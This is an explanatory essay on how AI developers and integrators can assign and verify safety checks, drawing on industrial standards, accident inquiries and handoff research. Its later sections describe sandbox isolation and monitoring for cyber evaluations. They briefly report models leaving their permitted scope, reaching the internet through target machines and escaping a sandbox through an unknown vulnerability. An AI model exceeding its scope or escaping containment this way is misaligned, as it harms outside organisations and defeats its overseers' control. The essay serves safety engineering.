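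The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as one of the contributing factors. It also concluded that switching off Volvo's functions without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety redundancy.

The crash only partly supports central control. If Volvo had made its emergency braking impossible to switch off, the woman might have lived, but a lock alone would have left Uber's test cars with two radar systems that could interfere with each other and two sources of braking commands. Making the systems compatible was an engineering problem that took knowledge from both companies to solve. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority when both ordered emergency braking. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, Volvo's functions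 stayed on.

Before the crash, it would have been especially useful to test whether the new system braked at least as well as the one it replaced. Uber was the obvious company to run that test, and Volvo was well placed to insist on it because Uber needed Volvo's help to switch the functions off. An AI developer has the same opportunity when an integrator asks it to turn off a safeguard.

### Anthropic's missing classifiers

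In May 2025, Anthropic deployed its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026). While the gap lasted, about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

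The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no one received the classifiers' alerts. The developer had kept this control for itself, and it was off for eleven months without any integrator having disabled anything.

A delegated safeguard also failed. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of them had no screening that could stop even a low-level malicious actor, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (2026) still includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 for similar cases, which was to vet partners closely to compensate when their work required weaker safeguards. On the feedback platforms, the safeguards were off by accident and the vetting was too weak to make up for it. If Anthropic never asked the vendors to screen for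 people seeking weapons, the vendors did not skip that check, because it was never assigned to them.

Once Anthropic knew of the gap, it ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that people had sent during the period, which a developer relying on scattered integrators could not easily have done. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, provided that Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts.

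Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. The Next Web reports that the company also concluded there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In its previous risk report, in February, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. That omission probably matters more than the flag, because nobody checks whether a filter is running on a route that nobody has listed.

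A simple test could have exposed the gap. For each way into the model, an engineer sends a harmless message that the classifier is known to block and confirms that the system blocks and records it. ISO 14971 requires this verification of device manufacturers, and a developer still needs it after moving a control in-house.

In both cases, a working safeguard was off for one part of the system's use. In the Tempe case, both companies knew this and had accepted it, but at Anthropic the people who would have objected apparently did not know. Preventing integrators from turning off the safeguard would have addressed only the problem in Tempe.

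### Five questions, and the refund test

A developer deciding whether to keep a check can work through five questions.

1. Can anyone remove the hazard by design, or block it automatically?
2. Who can see the hazard?
3. Does that party have the skill, the time and a reason to look for it?
4. Who can switch the control off, and would the developer notice?
5. If the check fails, how bad is the harm, and can anyone undo it?

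If the harm is severe and the developer can see it, the developer should run the check itself and test it on every route into the model. If the harm is mild and only the integrator can see it, the developer can reasonably delegate the check. The decision is harder when the harm is severe and only the integrator can see it. The developer can then withhold the model, or the risky feature, until it has evidence that the integrator has done the check.

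The software firm can prevent the double refund by having the payment system accept only one refund per item. The firm then only has to confirm that the payment system rejects a second refund, whatever the assistant sends it, instead of testing every argument a customer might make.

The firm is able to run this test but has less reason to, because the shop bears the loss. The shop should therefore ask for the result before launch. An engineer could also remove the limit in a later update without the laboratory noticing, so the firm has to repeat the test whenever it changes the payment software. If these precautions fail, nobody is hurt, but the shop loses some money and may recover only part of it.

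The laboratory should therefore delegate this test, but it should itself watch for tricks that work on refund assistants at many shops, since no single shop could see that pattern. If the firm had built the assistant on downloaded weights, the laboratory couldn't see the pattern either, and the firm would have to look out for new tricks on its own.

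## Writing a check that an integrator can carry out

A laboratory that delegates the refund test has to tell the software firm exactly what to do, because an instruction like "Test refunds before launch" leaves the firm to guess which refunds to try, which version of the assistant to test, and how many failures are too many. Companies that supply parts for factories, cars and railways have the same problem, and their safety standards include rules for putting their conditions in writing.

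### Safety manuals, assumptions of use and application conditions

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. Suppose a chemical plant buys a level sensor to stop a pump before a tank overflows. The manufacturer knows how often the sensor fails, but not what liquid is in the tank, what else is in the shutdown system, or how often the plant's staff can test it. The integrator knows these things but doesn't know the sensor's internal design. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) describes this division of knowledge and the safety manual, in which the manufacturer gives the integrator all the information it needs to build the part into a safe system.

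A part without a safety manual does not comply with IEC 61508, even if it has a certificate. The standard doesn't require certificates, and the 61508 Association warns that the figures on them may describe only the best case. An integrator who reads only the certificate misses the conditions on the safety claim, which are in the manual. The association wants each certificate to identify the manual and to state that the claim depends on following it.

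Like AI developers, suppliers of car parts sometimes build for products they haven't seen. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, calls a part developed before the supplier knows which car it will go into a "safety element out of context". The idea at first puzzled component makers, according to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*. The supplier has to imagine the car and record what it imagines as assumptions of use. These can include timing limits and safety mechanisms that the rest of the vehicle must provide, according to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026). The supplier then explains in a safety manual how the vehicle maker should integrate, configure, test and validate the part.

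Companies that work together from the start can divide the tasks in advance. BSI's *Road vehicles. Functional safety. Supporting processes* covers the ISO 26262 rules on "interfaces within distributed developments", meaning projects that several companies share. Under these rules, the customer and supplier sign a development interface agreement, which lists each safety activity, the company responsible for it and the documents they will exchange.

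A written list can still leave it unclear who is responsible for a task. OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, a specification for industrial communication, lists what a device's manual must contain. It makes one timing parameter the responsibility of the vendor, the integrator "or both", so each could leave the work to the other.

The European rail-signalling standard, EN 50129, has the most detailed rules for writing conditions, which it calls safety-related application conditions. A supplier must write one whenever it cannot fully control a hazard within its own product. The company that builds the product into a larger system must either show evidence that it has met the condition or pass all or part of it on to the next user. The last user may be the railway's operator or its maintenance staff.

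| Kind of condition | Who writes it | Who shows that it holds | If they can't meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety manual (IEC 61508) | The part's manufacturer | The system's integrator | The integrator can't rely on the manufacturer's safety claim, and needs a different design or part |
| Assumption of use (ISO 26262) | The part's supplier | The vehicle maker | The vehicle maker analyses the mismatch, then justifies it or has the vehicle or the part changed |
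| Development interface agreement (ISO 26262) | Customer and supplier together | Whichever company the agreement names | That company tells the other, and they change the plan |
| Application condition (EN 50129) | The product's supplier | The builder of the larger system | The builder passes it on, and its own safety case stays conditional on it |

The 2018 edition of EN 50129 (NEN, 2018) requires each condition to have a unique identifier, a named type of receiver and a link to at least one hazard. If nobody can name the hazard, either the condition isn't a safety condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. The receiver must be able to understand the condition without opening other documents, and an auditor must be able to check it. The standard also recommends keeping the list as short as possible and giving examples of how to comply.

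NEN's edition also lists common faults. Suppliers present product information as if it were a condition, or write conditions for hazards they could have eliminated in the design. Some conditions are ambiguous or impossible to apply. Sometimes a company believes it has applied a condition when it hasn't. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) replaced this edition in May 2026. Its draft, *prEN 50129* (2024), kept a clause on managing application conditions.

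Meta's request that developers perform safety testing tailored to their application would fail several of these requirements. It has a receiver only in a loose sense, it isn't tied to a particular hazard, and an auditor could not tell from the wording whether an integrator had done enough.

### Ariane 5 and the missing limit

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

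The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the system before lift-off and had no use afterwards. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this, but the engineers kept the function so that both rockets would have the same software.

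The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. The number never got that large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the conversion failed. The computer running the function shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup, with identical software, had done the same a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side.

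The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that could cause one and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test this belief. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification. The code contained no reference to why the three variables were unprotected, and there was so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to find the reasons.

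Partners at several contractual levels had made the decision together, so this was not simply a supplier withholding information from an integrator. But none of them had written down the limit as a restriction on the system's use. According to Lions, such a declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and here it would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

As a rail-style application condition, it might have read: "The horizontal velocity value must stay within the 16-bit range for as long as the alignment function runs." The condition would have gone to the company integrating the rocket, and the check would have been to run the real unit on simulated signals from the new trajectory. Lions concluded that this test was feasible and would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight,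 but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because it considered the units already qualified.

A software firm can make the same mistake with the refund limit. Suppose the limit works because the first shop's payment system gives every item a permanent number. The firm then sells the assistant to a second shop, whose system issues new numbers whenever someone edits an order. A customer there could edit the order and claim a second refund. The firm's test report from the first shop would be accurate but wouldn't help the second shop. The report should have stated the assumption about permanent numbers, and someone should have checked it at the second shop.

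### What checklist research recommends

Even a well-written condition depends on busy people carrying it out. Much of the research on this comes from airline cockpits. After a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off from Detroit because the crew had not extended its flaps and slats, US accident investigators asked for research into better ways to present checklists. According to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), their request led to two NASA reports, one on checklist design in 1990 and one on typography in 1992.

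For *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights, interviewed pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. They found that many checklists let pilots answer "set" or "checked", which a tired pilot can say without looking. One crew answered "checked and set" while their instruments still showed the speed settings for landing, and noticed the error only during the take-off roll. Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer with the actual value, such as the altimeter reading.

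The length of a checklist is harder to get right. Some aircraft had 76 items to check before the first engine start of the day, and pilots complained of skipping items on long lists. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1991), engineers who want to verify a system's configuration would list every item, while those who study human performance would allow for what people can manage. Degani and Wiener suggest dividing a long list into groups of related items. But a list can also be too short, and they thought one airline's brief Boeing 757 checklist tempted pilots to rely on memory.

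People miss fewer items on a checklist when they can mark each one off. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants that people miss about 1 item in 100 without a way to mark progress, and about 3 in 1,000 with one. If misses are independent, marking items off reduces the chance of missing at least one of 20 from about 18% to 6%.

The most critical items should come near the top of a checklist, because a crew is more likely to be interrupted the longer it spends on the list. Degani and Wiener put this ahead of their other advice on order, such as following the layout of the cockpit. They also recommend repeating the few critical items that may change, such as the flap setting after a runway change.

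A check can also come too early. One crew reached the fuel item before the fuel had arrived, put it off, and took off without refuelling. The crew estimated that the fuel had still not arrived at that point in about three quarters of departures from the airline's Denver base. When a check comes before the item is ready, people have to remember to return to it. Checking too late is also risky. On a Delta flight that crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth, the flap check came near the end of the taxi checklist, and the crew reached it while hurrying to take off. The first officer gave the correct answer less than a second after the question, but the flaps were not extended.

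These recommendations rest on observation, incident reports and earlier psychology research, not on trials that compared one checklist with another. Degani and Wiener call them considerations rather than specifications, and note that some of them conflict with each other. They also doubt that better design alone would solve the problem, since nobody can force a captain to use the checklist. The advice on habit probably matters most for checks that people repeat all day, such as reviewing loan decisions. The advice on timing and on recording actual values applies just as well to a test that an engineer runs once before an evaluation.

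### Anthropic's practices for outside testers

On 31 August 2026, after the incidents in Irregular's test environment, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own software or sandbox. Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

**Isolation.** By default, the sandbox should have no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model's API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model. The API keys should stay outside the sandbox. An engineer can test both requirements as written. Anthropic also wants the partner to verify the configuration before every evaluation, so both sides need to agree on what counts as one evaluation. For a batch of simulations with different settings, like Irregular's,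 one partner might verify once and another each time the settings change. Anthropic also calls for the sandbox to be "hardened" but gives no criterion for deciding whether it is.

When a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the partner to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Anthropic doesn't define "reliably", so this is a decision for the two companies to make and record rather than a pass-or-fail check for an engineer.

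**Validation before the engagement.** The partner should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision, without internet access and with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. The partner can easily show that it ran this test, but whether it tested enough is open to interpretation, because Anthropic asks for testing "at length", ideally inside a second sandbox, without setting a minimum. A model that finds no way out in an afternoon might still find one in a thousand longer runs.

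The partner should also confirm that each challenge is "solvable in principle", because models that can't complete a task tend to look for other ways to do it. The best evidence would be a complete solution, carried out in the environment the model will use. But the words "in principle" could let a partner approve a challenge from its design without solving it. Even a complete solution might not be enough, because the target machine could shut down partway through a later run, as one did in Anthropic's incidents. A better version of the check would require the target to stay available for the longest run the partner allows.

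**Scope.** Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Boundaries should be instructions, such as "Do not access the internet", rather than claims that the model has no access. A reviewer can check in seconds whether a boundary is worded as an instruction. An instruction to stay offline also remains valid if someone has left a connection open, which would make the claim false.

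Checking that the scope is complete is much harder. Irregular's instructions gave the target's internal addresses as well as its name, and a few models still went after the real company. Giving a model the target's addresses doesn't forbid it from going elsewhere. A scope that permits only the listed addresses is easier to check than one that tries to list everything forbidden.

A live monitor that has been given the scope should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run leaves the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. The partner can test this by staging a harmless breach and seeing whether the run stops. But Anthropic sets no time limit, so a monitor that reacts after ten minutes could arguably pass. Anthropic is more exact about its own evaluations, where its new classifier blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, then ends the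 task and alerts a person. Asking partners for the same would be sensible.

The published practices do not specify what records partners should keep or whether they should send any to Anthropic. Unless a contract covers this, a partner could follow every practice and Anthropic would have only the partner's own statement as evidence.

### Rewriting the isolation check

The instruction "Make sure the environment has no internet access" doesn't specify who should do this or when. It may also be impossible to follow literally, because the environment must connect to the developer's servers if the model runs there. The hazard is that a model will attack a real organisation through a connection nobody meant to leave open. The version below is for a test that the developer and the evaluation partner have agreed to run offline.

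| Part | The check |
|---|---|
| Owner | The partner's network engineer on duty, by name, with a named deputy. The developer names one person to receive the result. |
| Trigger | The environment is in its final form, and no run has started. |
| Method | Compare the machines that are running with those in the agreed design. From a computer outside the environment, contact a test server that the partner owns on the public internet. Then try to contact the same server from every machine on which the model could run commands, including its targets, both by name and by numerical address. Confirm that the permitted connection leads only to the model's API. |
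| Pass criterion | The machines match the design, the outside computer reaches the test server, and no attempt from inside does. The permitted connection reaches only the API. An attempt that nobody finished counts as a failure. |
| Evidence | The engineer's name, the time, the versions of the test and the configuration, the result for each machine, and the test server's own log. |
| Expiry | After 24 hours, at the end of the evaluation, or when anyone changes a machine, a network setting or the scenario, whichever comes first. |
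| Stop rule | No run starts or continues without a valid pass. If an attempt gets out, or the monitor sees traffic to any public address except the API, the engineer stops every run in the environment, disconnects it, keeps the logs and calls the developer's contact within an hour. Runs resume only after a repair, a new pass and the contact's written agreement. |

The check uses an outside computer because a broken test server would make every environment look sealed. It includes the target machines because Anthropic's research model reached the internet through them. The evidence follows EN 50129, which requires test reports to record who was responsible, which versions they tested and any unexpected results. The 24-hour and one-hour limits are judgement calls, and a partner whose environment changes more often might choose shorter ones.

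The engineer doesn't need the whole table during the test. Airlines keep a detailed version of each checklist for training and a short one for the cockpit, and a partner can do the same. On a Monday morning, for an environment with 12 machines, the completed short version might read:

1. Outside computer reached the test server at 09:02.
2. Machines in the design, 12; machines running, 12.
3. Attempts from inside, 24; attempts that got out, 0.
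4. Permitted connection reached the model's API and nothing else.
5. Configuration version, 41.
6. Check complete at 09:15; pass expires Tuesday at 09:15.

If a colleague adds a thirteenth machine that afternoon, the pass expires immediately, so the runs pause and the engineer repeats the check with 26 attempts. An evaluation that lasts two or three days, like Irregular's, would need the check at least two or three times, so a partner would probably want to automate it.

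A partner that decides it needs internet access for realism cannot pass this check and shouldn't reword it on its own. It has to take the condition back to the developer, as a rail supplier would, and the two companies have to agree on different protection before any run starts.

A pass shows that the configuration is closed, but not that a capable model couldn't force its way out. In the separate OpenAI incident, models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability, and an engineer who ran this check beforehand could have recorded a pass. The partner therefore still needs the supervised search for weaknesses and the live monitor.

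The refund test can take the same form with much less text. The software firm's payment engineer is responsible for the test and runs it before launch and after every change to the payment software. The engineer sends the payment system two refund requests for the same item and records both responses. If the system pays the second one, the shop keeps the assistant's refund tool switched off until the firm has fixed the fault and repeated the test.

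## How checks are lost when work changes hands

The refund test now has an owner, a trigger and a clear result, but the software firm can still lose it in a handoff. A handoff is the transfer of a task, and of knowledge about its state, from one person, shift or organisation to another. Suppose the payment engineer switches off the one-refund limit on a Thursday afternoon to correct some old orders, then goes on leave. A colleague finishes the corrections on Friday, and the shop opens the assistant to customers that evening. The firm could lose the test in at least five ways.

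1. The engineer doesn't tell the colleague that the limit is off.
2. The engineer changes the setting without logging it, and the firm's system asks for a test only when someone logs a change.
3. The engineer expects the colleague to run the test, and the colleague thinks the engineer already has.
4. The colleague restores the limit and also signs off the test, so nobody else looks for a mistake.
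5. The engineer is the only person who knows how to run the test.

Accident investigators have documented all of these, often several in the same accident.

### A wire count that three people left to each other

On 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of a stationary train near Clapham Junction in London and then struck a third. Thirty-five people died and nearly 500 were injured. The signal behind the stationary train had failed to turn red. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989) traced the failure to an old wire that a technician should have disconnected two weeks earlier.

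Everyone involved worked for the signalling department of British Rail's Southern Region. A design office drew the wiring diagrams, a senior technician named Hemingway did the wiring, a supervisor named Bumstead oversaw him, and a testing engineer named Dray had to approve the work before trains ran again. The department required an independent wire count, in which someone other than the installer checks the number of wires on each terminal against the diagram. At one fuse, the count would have revealed two wires where there should have been one.

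Hemingway rewired the signal's circuit on Sunday 27 November. Hidden concluded that Hemingway was interrupted just as he was about to deal with the old wire, and afterwards believed he had finished. He left one end of the wire attached to the fuse and the other bare and loose beside its old terminal. Two Sundays later he replaced the equipment next to it, and the bare end moved back against the terminal. Current could then reach the signal through the old wire even when a train was standing just beyond the signal.

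None of the three men counted the wires. Hemingway had never known anyone to count after him, and nobody had taught him to make a final count. Bumstead expected Hemingway to count as he worked. Bumstead himself spent the day outside with a track gang and never entered the relay room, where the wiring was. Dray thought counting was a job for the technicians and supervisors. Hidden held that Dray was responsible for making sure the count took place, though he could have delegated it to Bumstead. When counsel asked Bailey, the region's former head of testing, who else would have been doing the counts, he said he thought that, as it turned out, nobody was.

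A written instruction, SL-53, had called for wire counts since May 1987. Bumstead never received it. Dray found it in his in-tray without explanation and did not see it as his responsibility. Bailey believed it was not yet in force. Callander, the testing engineer before Dray, had glanced through it and filed it. According to Hidden, there would have been no count even if Callander or Bailey had been testing that day, so sending a more experienced tester would not have helped.

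Dray had taken over from Callander only weeks earlier, as a temporary replacement in a job he did not want. The two had overlapped for some weeks, but Callander saw Dray as a caretaker and never discussed his duties or SL-53 with him. The department lost little knowledge of wire counts when Callander left, because he had not been making sure they were done either. But he could have warned Dray that the depot was not following its own instruction.

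The remaining checks did not catch the mistake. Dray relied on a functional test, which shows whether the equipment works at the time, and the loose wire was not yet touching its terminal. He then signed a certificate stating that the work had passed tests in accordance with SL-53. Callander had drafted that wording because the old form cited a rule that had ceased to exist in 1972, but he had not followed SL-53 himself. Anyone reading the certificate would have assumed that somebody had counted the wires. On the second Sunday, Hemingway was supervising himself, and no testing engineer had to attend because he was replacing equipment with equipment of the same type.

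British Rail had received a clear warning three years before the Clapham accident. In November 1985 a signal failed near Oxted, partly because a terminal meant for one wire had two, and the inquiry called for full wire counts. The department then took 18 months to issue SL-53, and it ran no training course on testing before the accident.

Wire counts have since failed in another way. Before a collision at London Waterloo in 2017, engineers had connected temporary test equipment to the signalling. The extra wires did not appear on the design drawings or the wire count sheets, and testers seem to have left them out of the count. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), by Britain's rail accident investigators (RAIB), raised the concern that the industry may be forgetting the lessons of Clapham. The chief inspector, quoted in RAIB (2023), saw the same pattern in incidents in 2021 and 2022, when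 work on the signals had introduced a wiring fault that testing missed. An independent count compares the wiring with a document, so it offers little protection if nobody has told the person who keeps the document about a change.

### An inspector who had agreed to the shortcut

Nobody inspected the wiring at Clapham. An inspector did approve the repair that led to the crash of Air Midwest flight 5481, but he had himself helped decide how to do it. The plane crashed shortly after taking off from Charlotte, North Carolina, on 8 January 2003, killing all 21 people on board.

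The NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004) describes a chain of four companies. Raytheon Aircraft made the plane and published its maintenance manual. The airline, Air Midwest, hired Raytheon Aerospace to staff a maintenance station in Huntington, West Virginia. Raytheon Aerospace, which was separate from the manufacturer despite its name, provided the inspectors and a site manager and hired a subcontractor to supply the mechanics.

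On the night of 6 January, one of these mechanics found that the cables to the elevators were too slack. Elevators are hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the plane's nose up or down. The manual had no procedure for just tightening the cables, only one for setting up the whole elevator system. The mechanic and the inspector discussed which steps to leave out, and the inspector let him adjust only the tension. Afterwards the elevators could move down only about 7 degrees, half the normal 14 or 15. On the fatal flight the plane's weight was also too far towards the tail, and the pilots could not bring the nose down. The NTSB cited both problems in its finding of probable cause.

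US rules barred anyone from inspecting their own work on a safety-critical item such as the elevator cables. The inspector had not adjusted the cables himself, so he may have technically complied. But he was training the mechanic on the job and had approved the shortcut, so he was unlikely to find a fault that came from his own decision. He was also training a second mechanic that night. He had never trained two people while inspecting before, and had set up an elevator system only once.

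The mechanic and the inspector knew what work had actually been done, but the maintenance record cited the manual section containing the full procedure and described the operations check as normal. The contractor's and the airline's site managers worked days and only occasionally visited the hangar at night. They typically reviewed the previous night's paperwork, but this entry would have given them no reason to ask about skipped steps.

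FlightGlobal's *Safety board demands post-service checks following probe into 1900D* reports that mechanics did not have to test the flight controls after such maintenance. The pilots checked the elevators before take-off by moving the control column fully forward and back. The flight recorder, which took its reading from the column, registered 16.5 degrees of nose-down movement, more than double the elevators' actual movement. The plane had made nine flights since the repair, and the pilots of the last two had noticed nothing unusual.

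Although two contracts separated the airline from the mechanic, the NTSB counted the airline's lack of oversight at Huntington among the contributing causes. The others included the airline's maintenance procedures and documentation, and the inspector's failure to detect the fault.

The manual also gave mechanics a reason to skip steps, because it had no separate procedure for adjusting the cable tension. After the crash the manufacturer revised the full procedure and the airline revised its work card, but neither added a separate one for tension. A mechanic with a slack cable would still have to work through the full procedure or choose which steps to skip. In August 2003 another Beechcraft 1900D, Colgan Air flight 9446, had an accident after mechanics skipped a step of the manual in a different repair, according to the NTSB.

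### A door plug that nobody recorded opening

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) concluded that the four bolts securing the plug were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane.

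Spirit AeroSystems had supplied the fuselage to Boeing with the plug bolted in place. Boeing built the rest of the plane in Renton, Washington, where Spirit kept a team of contractors to repair defects in its own and its suppliers' work. The contractors could replace a damaged rivet, but only Boeing's door team could open or close the plug to give them access. Opening it required a removal record in Boeing's production system. The record would list the steps for restoring the plug and require an inspector to sign off on the result. Without the record, nothing in the system would prompt an inspection.

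| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Boeing finds five defective rivets beside the plug |
| 6 September | A Spirit contractor records replacing them, but Boeing finds them "just painted over" |
| 11 September | Boeing rejects Spirit's view that the damage is acceptable |
| 17 September | An entry in a message log notes that any removal needs a record first |
| 18 September | Someone opens the plug without creating a record |
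| 19 September | Someone closes the plug without its bolts, on a shift with no door team |
| 20 September | An inspector signs off the job from the paperwork |

The 17 September entry shows that people at Boeing knew about the requirement the day before someone ignored or forgot it. But the message log was a tool for requesting help and was not part of the plane's production record. Spirit's staff had no access to it. None of the Boeing and Spirit staff who gave statements said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

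The door team's most experienced member, who usually opened door plugs and wrote the removal record himself, was on leave on 18 and 19 September. Neither the door manager nor any of the team members on duty when the plug was opened had ever opened one. They had few chances to learn, because the factory had documented the task on only six planes since the start of 2022.

Other workers then dealt with the open plug, though they were not responsible for it. On the second shift on 18 September, a test team leader found it lying on a stand he had to move, so he strapped it up and left it hanging. The next evening, Boeing staff exchanged text messages about refitting the interior. One message included a photograph of the closed plug, with no bolts in the three visible positions. These staff worked on the interior and apparently did not recognise that bolts were missing.

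Boeing had one more chance to inspect the area. A general inspection of the fuselage wall was still open because of the rivets, but on 1 September staff had marked all but its last step as complete. If they had marked the steps that needed repeating around the plug, as they should have, someone would have looked again for defects such as open holes and might have noticed the missing bolts. The inspector who closed the job on 20 September confirmed that others had signed for the rivet repair but did not look at the plane. By then, a sidewall panel covered the plug. In service, the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch over many flights, which a routine preflight inspection could not have detected.

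Boeing's system holds 62 documented cases since 2018 of staff opening or removing one of these plugs during production, and each has a removal record. The true rate of compliance is unknown because the search could find only documented openings, and an undocumented opening followed by a correct closure might leave no trace. Counting the Alaska plane as the only failure would give a rate of 62 out of 63, or 98%, but would leave out any such openings.

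Boeing had good reason to suspect a wider problem. Its instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and gave more guidance on when a record was unnecessary than on when to create one. Boeing had revised it substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023. The instruction had also been involved in 16 regulatory compliance issues since 2018, some of them over missing records. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates Boeing, had accepted each of the company's corrective actions.

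After the accident, Boeing and Spirit designed a plug that depends less on records. Lanyards would keep removed bolts hanging in view. The interior crew could not fit the sidewall panel until two additional retaining devices were engaged, so they would find out that something was wrong when it did not fit. As of May 2025, the companies were still seeking certification.

### I-PASS and the evidence from hospitals

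Doctors hand over patients at every change of shift, so hospitals have had many opportunities to study the problem. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* identifies the start of the night shift as critical, because the night doctor takes on more patients, doesn't know most of them and has less supervision from senior colleagues.

I-PASS, a widely adopted method for these conversations, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by receiver. A doctor going home might explain that a patient with pneumonia is getting worse, summarise the treatment so far, ask for a blood test at ten, and say what to do if the patient's oxygen level falls. The night doctor then repeats the main points. If the night doctor thought the test was for ten the next morning, they can catch the mistake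 while both are still in the room.

In a 2014 study, Amy Starmer and colleagues compared errors before and after nine training programmes for junior doctors in the United States and Canada adopted the I-PASS handoff method. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (harm to patients from avoidable errors) fell by 30%.

A before-and-after comparison has no group of doctors who carried on as usual over the same months, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes at the hospitals, from doctors gaining experience, or from people taking more care because they knew researchers were counting errors. A coincidence is less likely across nine programmes than in one. But the programmes introduced the mnemonic as part of a bundle of measures, so the study can't show how much difference the mnemonic made on its own.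 *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* adds that the benefits are clear for junior doctors, but it is less certain whether the method lasts among experienced doctors and in other settings.

Later studies have shown more readily that staff follow the format than that patients do better. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handoffs from before the programme until 18 months after it. Eight of the nine elements they tracked improved, and at the end of the study staff were still following the format much better than before the programme. But they found no statistically significant difference in readmissions, urinary tract infections or blood clots. These outcomes depend on much besides handoffs, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

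*Effect of a Multispecialty Faculty Handoff Initiative on Safety Culture* (Fitzgerald, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) followed 567 staff physicians in 13 divisions of a children's hospital. The department's handoff score on a safety-culture survey rose from 46% to 54%. This score measures what the physicians thought of their handoffs, not how many errors they made. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* found improvement in every element of the handoff at a hospital in Sudan, despite shortages and divided information systems.

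Hospitals also have trouble keeping I-PASS going. *Addition of CORES* calls this the method's most evident limitation and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. A company that wants staff to pass on the same details every time should probably build the questions into software the staff already use.

### Using the method between companies

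I-PASS would have helped much more in some of these accidents than in others. At Huntington, the mechanic and the inspector both knew which steps they had skipped. If the form had included a field for incomplete steps, and they had filled it in honestly, the managers would have found out the next morning.

Hemingway could not have reported the old wire at Clapham, because he believed he had finished. A good handoff might still have exposed the missing count. If Dray had been required to repeat back who had counted the wires, he would have had no name to give. This would have worked only if the form had included a question about the count, and a tester in 1988 could easily have treated that question as a formality, as Dray treated the certificate.

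At Renton, nobody has admitted to knowing that the plug's bolts were out. A method for handover conversations is of little use when the person who opened the plug never talks to the person who closes it. A tag on the plug would have been better, since anyone who came across it could have read that the bolts were out.

The software firm could adapt I-PASS for the Thursday handoff with a short written note.

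| On the ward | Between engineers or companies | The refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the work can proceed | No. The limit is off, and so is the assistant's refund tool. |
| Patient summary | What has changed, and in which version | Limit switched off at 15:00 on Thursday to correct 40 old orders; 25 done |
| Action list | What remains, with a name for each task | The colleague corrects 15 orders and restores the limit. A second engineer runs the refund test. |
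| Contingency planning | What to do if something goes wrong | If the test fails, or nobody is free to run it, the refund tool stays off. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the position and accepts the tasks | The colleague and the second engineer each reply in their own words. |

The note assigns the test to a second engineer so that the colleague doesn't approve their own work. It also lists the remaining tasks, because if it listed only completed work, the colleague would have to guess whether the test had been run.

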